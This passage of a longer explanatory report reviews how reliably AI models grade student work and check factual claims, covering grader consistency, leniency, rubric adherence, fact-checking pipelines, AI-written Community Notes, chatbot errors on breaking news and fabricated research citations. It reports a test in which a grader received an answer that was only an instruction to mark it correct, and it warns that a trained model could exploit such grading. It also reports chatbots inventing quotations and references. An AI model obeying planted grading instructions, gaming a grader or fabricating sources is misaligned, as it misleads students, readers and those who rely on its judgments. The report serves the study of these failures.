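One remedy is to run the grader several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, the majority needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and 15 runs for the least stable questions. This makes the verdict more repeatable, but 11 runs cost 11 times as much as one, and most of the runs can still make the same mistake.

### When every run agrees and the grade is wrong

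In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers. They gave it the question, a reference answer, a rubric and the student's answer. They ran it ten times on each answer and accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed. Otherwise, the answer would go to a person.

At the strictest setting, which in effect required all ten runs to agree, the model graded 85.6% of the answers as right or wrong. Those grades matched the human label 81.1% of the time. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but probably not enough to explain the disagreements.

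The filter did pick out doubtful cases. At the loosest setting, the model graded 98.2% of the answers and was right on 77.4% of them. These figures imply that it was right on only about half of the extra answers it graded, which the strict setting had passed to people.

The model was much less accurate on a version of the dataset with five categories, such as "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", than on the version with two. In a single run, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. The strict setting was also less useful with five categories. The model graded only 54% of the answers, down from 92.8% at the loosest setting, while its accuracy on graded answers rose only from 59.3% to 64.1%.

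### Lenient graders and cautious ones

When grading with five categories, Qwen was generally more lenient than the human markers. It often gave "partially correct" to answers that people had marked as irrelevant. Researchers detect leniency by tabulating the grader's marks against the experts' marks and checking whether the errors lean in one direction. Leniency can't be seen from accuracy alone, because marks that are too high and marks that are too low count equally as errors.

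Deng and colleagues also tested whether the model would give credit to answers that contained no work. They replaced students' answers with fixed texts such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. The model rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the failures, the answer was just the word "solution", and the model appeared to fill in the missing explanation from the reference answer. This failure rate may be tolerable in a class where hardly anyone submits such answers. It would be more serious if the grades were used to train a model, because that model could happen to produce such an answer and receive high scores for it repeatedly.

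Leniency can also be hard to see because it depends on the quality of the work. *ШІ не здатен адекватно оцінювати тексти, написані людиною*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge that tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on 761 essays by psychology students at three British universities. The systems tended to give marks near the middle of the scale. Essays that people had given 75 usually scored a few points lower, and those given 50 usually scored a few points higher. If half the essays were of each kind, these errors could cancel out and leave the average mark correct. Comparing AI and human marks at each level of quality would reveal the pattern.

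The AI marks matched the university's marks 63% of the time at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often two human markers at the same university would agree. The AI systems were least accurate near the boundaries between degree classes and between a pass and a fail, where a few points matter most to the student.

### Length and the grader's own style

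In the British study, the AI systems gave higher marks than people did for long essays, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. Norman and colleagues also looked for a preference for length but found almost none. For all 21 graders, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

The two results need not conflict, since one concerns university essays marked on a scale and the other concerns pairs of chatbot answers compared under one particular prompt. Still, a correlation so close to zero is surprising. People often prefer longer answers for good reasons, such as an extra example or a step that the shorter answer leaves out, and a grader that agreed with them should show some of the same preference. Norman and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared.

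A more direct test for length bias is to pad an answer with sentences that add no content and grade it again. If the score rises, the grader is rewarding length. A correlation between length and score isn't enough to show this, because longer answers may also be better.

Dev and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own answers, as another known bias. It is harder to demonstrate than an order effect, because a model that ranks its own answers first may actually be the best in the test. Researchers need expert marks for the same answers to check whether the grader overrates its own answers more than the others. Developers can reduce the risk by using a grader from a different company, although that grader will have preferences of its own.

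### Rubrics that the overall score does not follow

A rubric should make a grade easier to check, because a reader can see how the parts add up. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the parts explain the overall grade. They had four models compare answers from Arena-Hard on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They then looked for a formula that would predict the verdict from the five scores.

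The best formula left 26% of the variation in the overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained when the model reasoned first and up to 90% when it did not. Taken at face value, the 90% figure means that the scores for the five criteria were almost unrelated to the final verdict.

Some of this unexplained variation is expected, because the prompt told the grader to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question. Correctness should count for more in a math problem than in a birthday poem, so a single formula for all 500 prompts would leave some variation unexplained even if the grader followed the rubric perfectly. This probably can't account for a figure as high as 90%, and it doesn't explain why the models differ so much on the same rubric.

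The scores on separate criteria were also suspiciously correlated. For most pairs, the correlation was above 0.93, so an answer that scored high on one criterion nearly always scored high on the other. Good answers may be good in several ways, but a more complete answer should often be less concise. The graders seem to have based all five scores on one overall judgment of the answer.

This inconsistency is not visible in Arena-Hard's final ranking. The benchmark converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate each player's strength from wins and losses. After the conversion, the five criteria explained almost all of the variation between models. The ranking looks orderly because the ratings average over hundreds of inconsistent verdicts. The study covers only one benchmark, and all four graders are old by now, so newer models may follow rubrics more closely.

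Dev and colleagues compared ways of grading with AI and found that the simplest, a single prompt with the original rubric, generally did best. They used answers that experts had marked: school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbot replies to harmful requests. On the replies to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error with this method was 9.8% of the scale. When the researchers split the rubric into smaller criteria with separate weights, the error rose to 23.5%. On the essays, the same change made almost no difference.

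Having another model rewrite the rubric did not consistently help either, and neither did automatically tuning the prompt on artificial examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fitted those examples too closely.

### What cheaper marking buys

With the simple prompt, GPT-4.1's scores for the school essays differed from the experts' by an average of 13.4% of the scale, or about two thirds of a point on a scale from 1 to 6. Dev and colleagues also had three administrative assistants mark some of the essays with the same rubric. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's average error was 3 percentage points lower than the administrative assistants'. On the biology answers, its average error was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, but this difference could be due to chance.

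The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 used less than a thousandth as much time and money as the handful of non-experts it was compared with. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could replace experts, but it is probably a better choice than crowd workers without special training, as well as a cheaper one. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The savings are also large in public exams. A Texas official told KSAT that marking the essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, and delay results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading exams in 2026, so the extra cost would be roughly $5 or $6 per student. Whether human marking is worth that much is a political question, but at that price the state could afford to have people reread many more of the doubtful cases.

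Human marking is imperfect too. Yagubyan cites an estimate that human evaluators of generated text are inconsistent in about 20% of pairwise comparisons, which makes a flip rate of 13.6% look less alarming. *Research & Expertise*, from the testing contractor Measurement Incorporated, describes a study in which carefully calibrated language models came close to human scores on young children's writing. The models did better than an older engine on organization and style, but worse on the development of ideas and on surface features. All the systems showed differences between groups of students.

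*More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, head of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said AI could already cut costs and increase accuracy in the exam system, but was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking. He told members of parliament that AI was not ready to mark students' work alone, because it still made mistakes and its marks were hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. He was willing to let it look for unusual patterns in human examiners' marks. If the AI wrongly flags a mark, someone rereads a script unnecessarily, but the student's mark stays the same.

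## How does an AI system check a factual claim, and who uses such checks?

An AI claim checker may receive only a paragraph from a news article, so it has to identify the claims in the paragraph and then find evidence about them. Professional fact-checkers mostly use these systems as assistants and make the final decision themselves, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rumor gets the verdict directly.

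### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a 2024 article about the invented city of Averton says that Mayor Lind took office in 2014. It continues: "Since then, rents in the city have doubled and the council has built only 200 homes, fewer than any other in the region, which is a disgrace."

The checker first splits this sentence into four claims: one about rents, one about the number of homes, one comparing Averton with other councils, and one calling the situation a disgrace.

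The system then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, a step researchers call decontextualization. For example, "since then" becomes "between 2014 and 2024", and "the city" becomes "Averton". Sometimes the text doesn't contain the missing information, so a prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the model to answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

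The checker then chooses which claims to check, dropping opinions such as "a disgrace". *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a system that treats everything as checkable may unfairly penalize a text for its examples and hypotheticals. Fact-checkers also use software to find claims worth their time. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals in June and July 2024. One of them, a Nigerian journalist, noticed that a tool for monitoring live debates seemed to pick out figures and words such as "highest" and "most". By that rule, it would probably flag the Averton sentence.

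The order of these steps varies. Some systems look for checkable sentences first and split them last, and others skip the selection entirely.

The system then searches for evidence. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline that looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim before searching for new evidence. For Averton, the best evidence would be official rent statistics and the council's building records. Warren and colleagues report that automated systems often use Wikipedia or news articles instead, while the fact-checkers they interviewed wanted the original document or dataset.

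The checker now compares each claim with the evidence. In this example, the results are:

| Claim after rewriting | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rents in Averton doubled between 2014 and 2024 | Official statistics give $600 a month for 2014 and $1,200 for 2024 | Supported |
| Averton's council built only 200 homes between 2014 and 2024 | The council's records list 350 | Contradicted |
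| Averton's council built fewer homes in that period than any other council in the region | Most of the other councils built more, but two publish no figures | Not settled |

The last verdict depends on how well the checker searched. The two missing figures may be in a printed report that nobody has put online.

Finally, the system writes an explanation. It should say that rents did double, that the council built 350 homes, not 200, and that the comparison with other councils remains open. A reader could not tell from a single label such as "half true" which parts of the claim are true. Some fact-checking organizations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, therefore publish verdicts of a sentence or more.

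### How an early mistake spoils the verdict

If the checker drops the date when it rewrites the first claim, the claim becomes "Rents in Averton have doubled." The search might then return the latest annual report, in which rents rose from $1,150 to $1,200. The report is accurate and the checker compares it correctly with the rewritten claim, but the verdict "contradicted" is a false alarm.

Checking two claims as one can cause errors in either direction. If a system checks the claims about rents and the number of homes together and finds only the rent statistics, it may mark both as supported and miss the wrong number of homes. If it finds only the council's records, it may mark both as contradicted, and a reader could conclude that rents had not doubled.

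Splitting a claim can also lose the connection between its parts. Suppose the article had said that rents doubled *because* the council built so few homes. A system might check the rents and the homebuilding separately and find evidence for both, without checking whether one caused the other. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this by judging the evidence against the full claim, so that evidence that merely accompanies the claim doesn't count as support.

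The model that splits the text into claims can also introduce an error by replacing a detail in the text with one it learned in training. If it learned that the council built 350 homes, it may write 350 into the claim, although the article says 200. The council's records then support the rewritten claim, so the check misses the article's mistake. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) studies this failure in controlled tests but does not measure how often it happens in deployed systems.

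Errors in splitting text into claims seem to be fairly rare, at least for AI-written answers. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, and 13 others needed the surrounding text to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, had splitting problems in 11 of 120 text segments, and most were minor. But if such problems were independent, a text with ten segments would have about a 62% chance of containing at least one problem. Social media posts are probably harder to split because of their irony and missing context.

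It isn't clear whether splitting a sentence into parts makes verdicts more accurate overall. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results. A more certain advantage of splitting is that a person can see which part failed and which evidence the system used for it.

### Three questions about a source

Suppose the explanation cites a council report for the figure of 350 homes. A reader could ask three questions:

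- Does the report exist?
- Does it say that the council built 350 homes?
- Did the council really build 350 homes?

If an answer cites a council report for the claim that 350 homes were built, a program can largely check whether the report exists by opening the link. Checking whether the report supports the claim requires reading it, because 350 might be the number of homes approved, not built. Checking whether the claim is true requires evidence from outside the report, because the council may have miscounted.

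AI systems can fail at any of these points. Fact-checkers told Sahnan and colleagues that language models cite web addresses that do not exist. An American journalist in the study by Warren and colleagues said she would click through to every source to "make sure it says what the AI says it says", but that check doesn't show whether the source is reliable. Full Fact reports that one of Google's Gemini models falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

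Systems advertised as having "verified sources" may have checked only that the sources exist. X, for example, tests new AI systems before they can publish notes on its Community Notes service. At least 95% of a system's 50 most recent test notes must have links that load. Two other tests screen for abuse and predict whether people will find the notes helpful. A system could pass all three with links to real pages that don't support its notes.

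### Professional fact-checking organizations

More than half of professional fact-checking organizations now use AI tools regularly. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organizations in 71 countries in February 2026 for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026). Of those that answered the questions about AI, 53.3% had integrated AI tools into their work, and another 27.7% had tested but not adopted them. The share that used no AI fell from 20% in 2024 to 5.1% in 2025.

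Fact-checkers most often used AI for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%), while 30.7% used it for writing or editing. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role. Only 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier, even though fact-checkers' use of AI had grown.

In this arrangement, the fact-checker sees the AI's output first and can discard it. Colleagues and editors then usually review the article before publication. At one Polish organization, the whole team has to agree. Readers see the finished article and may not know that AI contributed to it. Forty percent of organizations said they tell readers when AI played a significant part, while about half said the question did not apply to them.

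Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professionals for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* and found that some organizations also offer chatbots that answer the public's questions about claims. People who use these chatbots can see the AI's answer before any fact-checker does.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes lets volunteers add corrections and missing context to posts on X. Since September 2, 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. Volunteers rate every proposed note, and the rating form labels notes written by AI. X shows a note to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

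Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran one of these AI systems from November 2025 to January 2026 and describe it in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The system searched the web and X, judged whether there was enough evidence for a note, drafted one and filtered out weak drafts. It published 1,614 notes for rating. It could work only on posts that enough users had already flagged, so human notes often came first.

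The largest system belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind Community Notes. The company's staff describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In four weeks of June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone.

Human raters can overrule any note this system proposes, but they never see most of its decisions. In those four weeks, 682,889 posts entered the largest of the four feeds it works from. A model discarded about 83% of them as unlikely to earn a helpful note. The system drafted notes on 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981, and had a note shown on 946. (Some posts got another chance in a smaller feed, after more users had questioned them.)

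A draft note goes through several filters before submission. For posts with pictures or video, one filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a photo is old, the source has to contain exactly the same photo. Another filter compares the draft with recent notes that raters liked or disliked. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

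These filters save volunteers a lot of work, but they mostly predict whether people will rate a note helpful, so they could discard an accurate note on a divisive subject before any rater sees it. A human contributor can still write a note from scratch, and in June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. But a reader who sees a post without a note can't tell whether an AI system judged the post accurate, rejected its own draft or never checked the post.

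Professional fact-checkers see AI notes as useful for speed and scale but want humans to review them, according to *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026). The paper draws on interviews with the same 29 people between May and September 2025, mostly before the first AI system joined Community Notes, so these views were largely predictions. The fact-checkers also doubted the human part of the system, saying that the need for agreement between opposing camps often delays notes or keeps them from appearing.

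### Asking a chatbot directly

When a person asks a chatbot whether a picture is real, no editor or rater checks the answer before she sees it. She can ask again or look at the sources herself, but nobody else is likely to notice a wrong answer.

Some people ask in public by replying to a post on X with a question such as "@grok is this true?" X treats these replies as a sign that the post may need a Community Note. Asking one AI system can therefore lead another to check the post, and people will rate the second system's answer.

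In February 2026, Full Fact began testing what chatbots tell people about claims in the news. Its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models shortly before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, but it does not say how many answers it checked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

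The second round of questions showed how much the answers can depend on human fact-checkers. Every model that had said a fake picture of a broken plane window was real gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Some of the corrected answers on other claims cited Full Fact. Chatbots might find fewer corrections if fact-checkers published less, and 76% of the organizations in the network's survey described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

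Asking again did not always produce a correct answer. Grok's first answer included a made-up quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. A later answer left out the quotation but included the false claim that he was not the mayor.

Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also said the test did not reflect the ordinary ChatGPT, and that links to social media posts differ from the underlying images and videos. These are fair objections to using the results to rank products. They also show how hard it is for an outsider to check what users are told, since Full Fact could not tell which model versions the apps were using.

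### Checking research papers

Authors, peer reviewers and journal editors can use similar methods to check a research paper. The easiest part to automate is looking up each reference in a library catalogue, which can expose an invented title. The lookup does not show whether a real paper contains the result it is cited for, or whether that result is sound.

A paper's own findings are harder to check because there may be no outside evidence to compare a new result with. An AI claim checker may have to look for internal errors instead, such as a percentage that doesn't match the numbers in a table.

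An author who runs the check before submitting the paper can ignore the verdict. If a journal runs it, the editor sees the verdict and decides what to do. The editor should ask the author before rejecting anything, because a catalogue may lack an obscure book.

### What fact-checkers need and don't get

The interview studies are small, and fact-checkers have an interest in showing that AI can't replace them. But their complaints are specific, and many are about work they had already tried to do with these tools.

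Professional fact-checkers want to trace each verdict to its sources. Most of those who spoke to Warren and colleagues said readers should be able to repeat a fact-check themselves. For that, an AI tool would need to show what it searched for, which documents it opened and why it chose them. Some fact-checkers avoided paid tools because readers might not have access to them. One fact-checker was given a transparent but, for her, useless explanation of how a tool worked, a 20-page academic paper on deep learning.

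This is harder because a reader who asks the same chatbot the same question may get a different answer. The professionals in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* listed this uncertainty among their persistent problems. A fact-checker can save the original answer, but that only proves what the chatbot said on that occasion.

A confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. One Polish fact-checker asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score made him more skeptical and that he wanted the reason for the doubt, such as evidence coming from a scientist with several retracted papers.

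Smaller languages get worse support. In the 2026 survey, 36.5% of organizations named poor support for languages other than English as a challenge. Support can also be poor for English speakers, as the Nigerian journalist found when tools did not understand his accent. An Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool built in her own country. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) also found weaker results in underrepresented languages, but the newest models it tested, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024. Translating a claim into English may hide part of the weakness, because a fluent translation can lose a local meaning that determines whether the claim is true.

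Fact-checkers also need explanations they can publish. Four experts told Sahnan and colleagues that a good article explains where a claim came from, what it might mean and how the evidence leads to the verdict. One expert said AI tends to summarize the evidence instead of making the argument.

Sahnan and colleagues built Qraft, which writes fact-checking articles from a claim, a verdict and evidence supplied by a fact-checker. One model plans the article, another writes it, and a third generates questions about unclear passages and suggests changes. Qraft did better than several other AI writing systems, but professional fact-checkers still found its articles considerably worse than those by experts. Qraft used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might well close some of the gap.

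Better writing could also make a wrong verdict more convincing. One of the experts said that language models invent arguments to fit a verdict they have already reached, even when the evidence clearly contradicts it. Qraft starts from a verdict that a person supplies, so if that person is wrong, it may write a persuasive article for the wrong conclusion.

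## How often are AI fact-checks wrong, and why?

AI claim checkers do much better when a person has already published a good check of the same claim. In one large test, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 27% of political claims from memory and on 86% when it also received summaries of fact-checks. On breaking news, which nobody has checked yet, chatbots have called fake pictures real and placed genuine videos in the wrong country.

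### Political claims with a known verdict

The American organization PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire", its label for claims that are false and ridiculous. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to reproduce these ratings for 6,137 claims. The study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

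The main score is macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six labels. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had F1 scores of 0, 0.26, 0, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.11, so its macro F1 was about 0.14. Because every label counts equally, a model can't do well by repeating the most common verdict. One that always answered "false" would be right about 31% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.08.

The table shows macro F1 for the four models tested both with and without web search. In the last column, the models received six summaries of PolitiFact articles instead of web search.

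| Model | From memory | With web search | With fact-check summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |

Models that reason before answering did little better than ordinary ones. Three of the four scored higher than a comparable ordinary model, by an average of 0.06, and the fourth scored slightly lower. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.38.

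DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate. The average gain in the table is about 0.19, but that average combines two large gains with two small losses. The Gemini models apparently made little use of search, since Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so its searches often found the published verdict.

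These scores probably understate how well the models serve someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Macro F1 penalizes a model as much for answering "false" instead of "mostly false" as for answering "true". Even GPT-4o with search and summaries gave the right label to only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, but it probably called most of the others "false", which would mislead nobody. DeVerna and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false.

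### Did the summaries give away the answer?

GPT-3.5 summarized 24,451 PolitiFact articles in one paragraph each. For each claim, a search program added the three, six or nine most similar summaries to the prompt. Macro F1 rose by an average of 233%.

One objection is that the model only had to recognize the right summary and copy its verdict. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the model was given six summaries, the one about the claim itself was among them 98% of the time.

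DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment seems to be weak evidence for this, because the summaries given to the models included fact-checkers' verdicts, which a model can copy without weighing any evidence. A better test would remove the verdicts and analysis from the summaries and leave only the facts the fact-checkers had collected.

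The result is still useful for claims that fact-checkers have already checked, which politicians and social media users often repeat. The matching is also not trivial for every model, since Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.38 with six summaries.

The 233% figure also depends heavily on how badly the models did at first. With six summaries, GPT-4o improved by 241% and its search version by only 21%, although they finished with similar scores of 0.90 and 0.92.

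The models did badly when the right summary was missing. They often gave a verdict even though the prompt told them to answer "not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. The right summary was rarely missing in the test, because the database covered every claim, but it would be missing very often when people use a checker on new claims.

### Search adds both right and wrong verdicts

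Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested claims that often had no published verdict. They had language models write news stories with deliberate errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or a tennis final on the wrong date. They extracted 697 claims by hand from GPT-4o's 47 stories. GPT-4o then judged each claim twice, first without search results and then with up to five from Google, and the researchers checked its verdicts.

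| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) |
| Correct verdict for a wrong reason | 5 (0.7%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| Wrong verdict | 33 (4.7%) | 92 (13%) |
| No verdict | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |

With search, GPT-4o gave 144 more correct verdicts and 59 more wrong ones. Of the verdicts it gave, 9% were wrong without search and 16% were wrong with it. That may be a good trade for a journalist who will check the evidence anyway, but it is a worse one for somebody who asks a chatbot and then shares the answer.

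The researchers traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results and 10 to searches that found nothing. In the other 27 cases, GPT-4o reasoned badly about the results it had.

Search helped only with the false claims. With search, GPT-4o correctly judged 371 of the 532 false claims, up from 201 without it. But it correctly judged only 111 of the 165 true claims, down from 143, and wrongly rejected 24, up from 4. GPT-4o may have treated a lack of evidence as evidence against a claim. When the search returned nothing, it still gave a verdict 65% of the time, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list prompted it to guess "false". This guess was usually right in their collection, where three quarters of the claims were false. In an ordinary newspaper, where most claims are presumably true, guessing "false" would cause many more false alarms.

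Without search, GPT-4o failed to give a correct and properly reasoned verdict on 80% of the claims from local news stories, compared with 39% of those from national ones. Few websites report local details such as which park in Watertown, Massachusetts, is hosting a free rave.

GPT-4o is an old model, and it received only short extracts from each page. Current systems can open the pages and search again if the first results are poor, so their error rates are probably lower. They still have to decide when to give up, and a system that always gives a verdict will sometimes be guessing.

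### News that nobody has checked yet

Full Fact tested this harder case by questioning GPT-5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini before publishing its own findings.

Of the 39 major errors it listed, 33 came from before publication and six from afterwards. Most of these entries describe a single claim, but several models could get the same claim wrong. The 33 entries contain about 60 wrong answers when counted by model, out of an unknown total. Professional fact-checkers had thought these claims worth investigating, so the claims were probably harder than most questions people ask.

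Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 entries. Grok and one Gemini model said that a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral was real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defenses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. It appears in seven of the 33 entries, so the outdated models Google complained about can't explain all of the errors. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images themselves, which may explain more of them.

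Breaking news is hard to fact-check partly because the evidence may not exist yet. Suppose a picture of a flooded railway station in Averton starts to spread one morning. A human fact-checker can telephone the station, but a chatbot that searches the web may find only posts sharing the picture and perhaps an article based on them. The chatbot may mistake the agreement between these sources for confirmation, when they all copied the same picture.

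Models can also misidentify old footage with a new caption, because the correct information may be online under a different event and date. Four of the five models said that a video of a march in September 2025 showed another march by the same movement in May 2026. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire in Glasgow, it named a street in Tel Aviv and said the video matched footage an Israeli news outlet had posted on October 26, 2024. A reader might easily take such detail as a sign that ChatGPT had found the original.

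The models that corrected themselves after Full Fact published its articles could draw on fact-checkers' work, as could the models that received PolitiFact's summaries. Even with the articles online, two Gemini models kept saying that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that the models they tested might do worse on it.

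### AI notes that raters preferred to human ones

The most favorable field evidence comes from X's Community Notes. Li and Bakker compared the 1,614 notes by their AI system with 1,332 notes that people wrote about the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. They scored "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

Politically neutral raters gave human notes an average rating of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The difference was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When volunteers rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating in 71.0% of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 15.8% and preferred the human one in 13.2%. The AI's advantage was small, but it was measured with real users on a live platform rather than paid participants.

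But X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes to everyone, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. This is partly because the human note on a post usually came first and collected more ratings, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

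All of this measures whether people found the notes helpful. Raters can judge whether a note is clear and neutral, and can check whether its links support it. They are much less able to tell whether the source is wrong or a picture is genuine.

Raters' reasons fit this pattern. They praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and independent ratings of the cited websites were also slightly higher for the AI notes. But among raters with some criticism of a note, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can write fact-checks that people with different politics accept, but not that they are more accurate than human ones.

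Raters were also more likely to say an AI note was unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%). The system often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. It had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which fits the trouble Full Fact's chatbots had with fake pictures. Li and Bakker suggest adding a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture.

The system's misses are harder to assess. It declined to write a note on 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and on another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. As with SpaceXAI's system, raters never saw those decisions.

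### References that do not exist

References in research papers are easier to audit than most claims, because a cited paper either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found.

Some real references always fail this kind of search, for example because software garbled the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers, assuming the trend up to August continued, but did not confirm them individually. The estimate would be too high if real references had also become harder to find, but it leaves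 out references with a real title but other invented details.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that checked individual references. The audit looked up each reference by its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or PubMed number and compared the record with the reference. If the two did not match, it searched for the title in four databases. Software and a language model then filtered out likely false alarms, and people checked the results. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 by early 2026.

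Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central, the collection of biomedical papers that the *Lancet* audit sampled, gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. That is twice what the audit found in more than three years. The two methods count different things, and the audit's total is probably too low because the audit verified only references with an identifier.

Confirming that a paper does not exist can take a lot of work. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a citation to "Heimdallr", supposedly a paper from a 2021 operating systems conference. The researchers found nothing in two databases and then went through the conference's complete proceedings. The paper that cited "Heimdallr" appeared at a conference in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so a chatbot is unlikely to have invented the reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research,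 counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches found no valid record and it contained provably false details.

Fabricated citations can also have working links. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote literature reviews about mental health, and 35 of its 176 references were fabricated. It supplied DOIs for 33 of these, and 21 of the DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

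Peer review seems to catch few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from their first online versions to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions. These audits mainly test whether the cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim.

### Tools that flag real references

Journals could check references automatically before publication, but the available tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand, confirming that 71 were sound and finding problems such as wrong titles or broken DOIs in the other 33.

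| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
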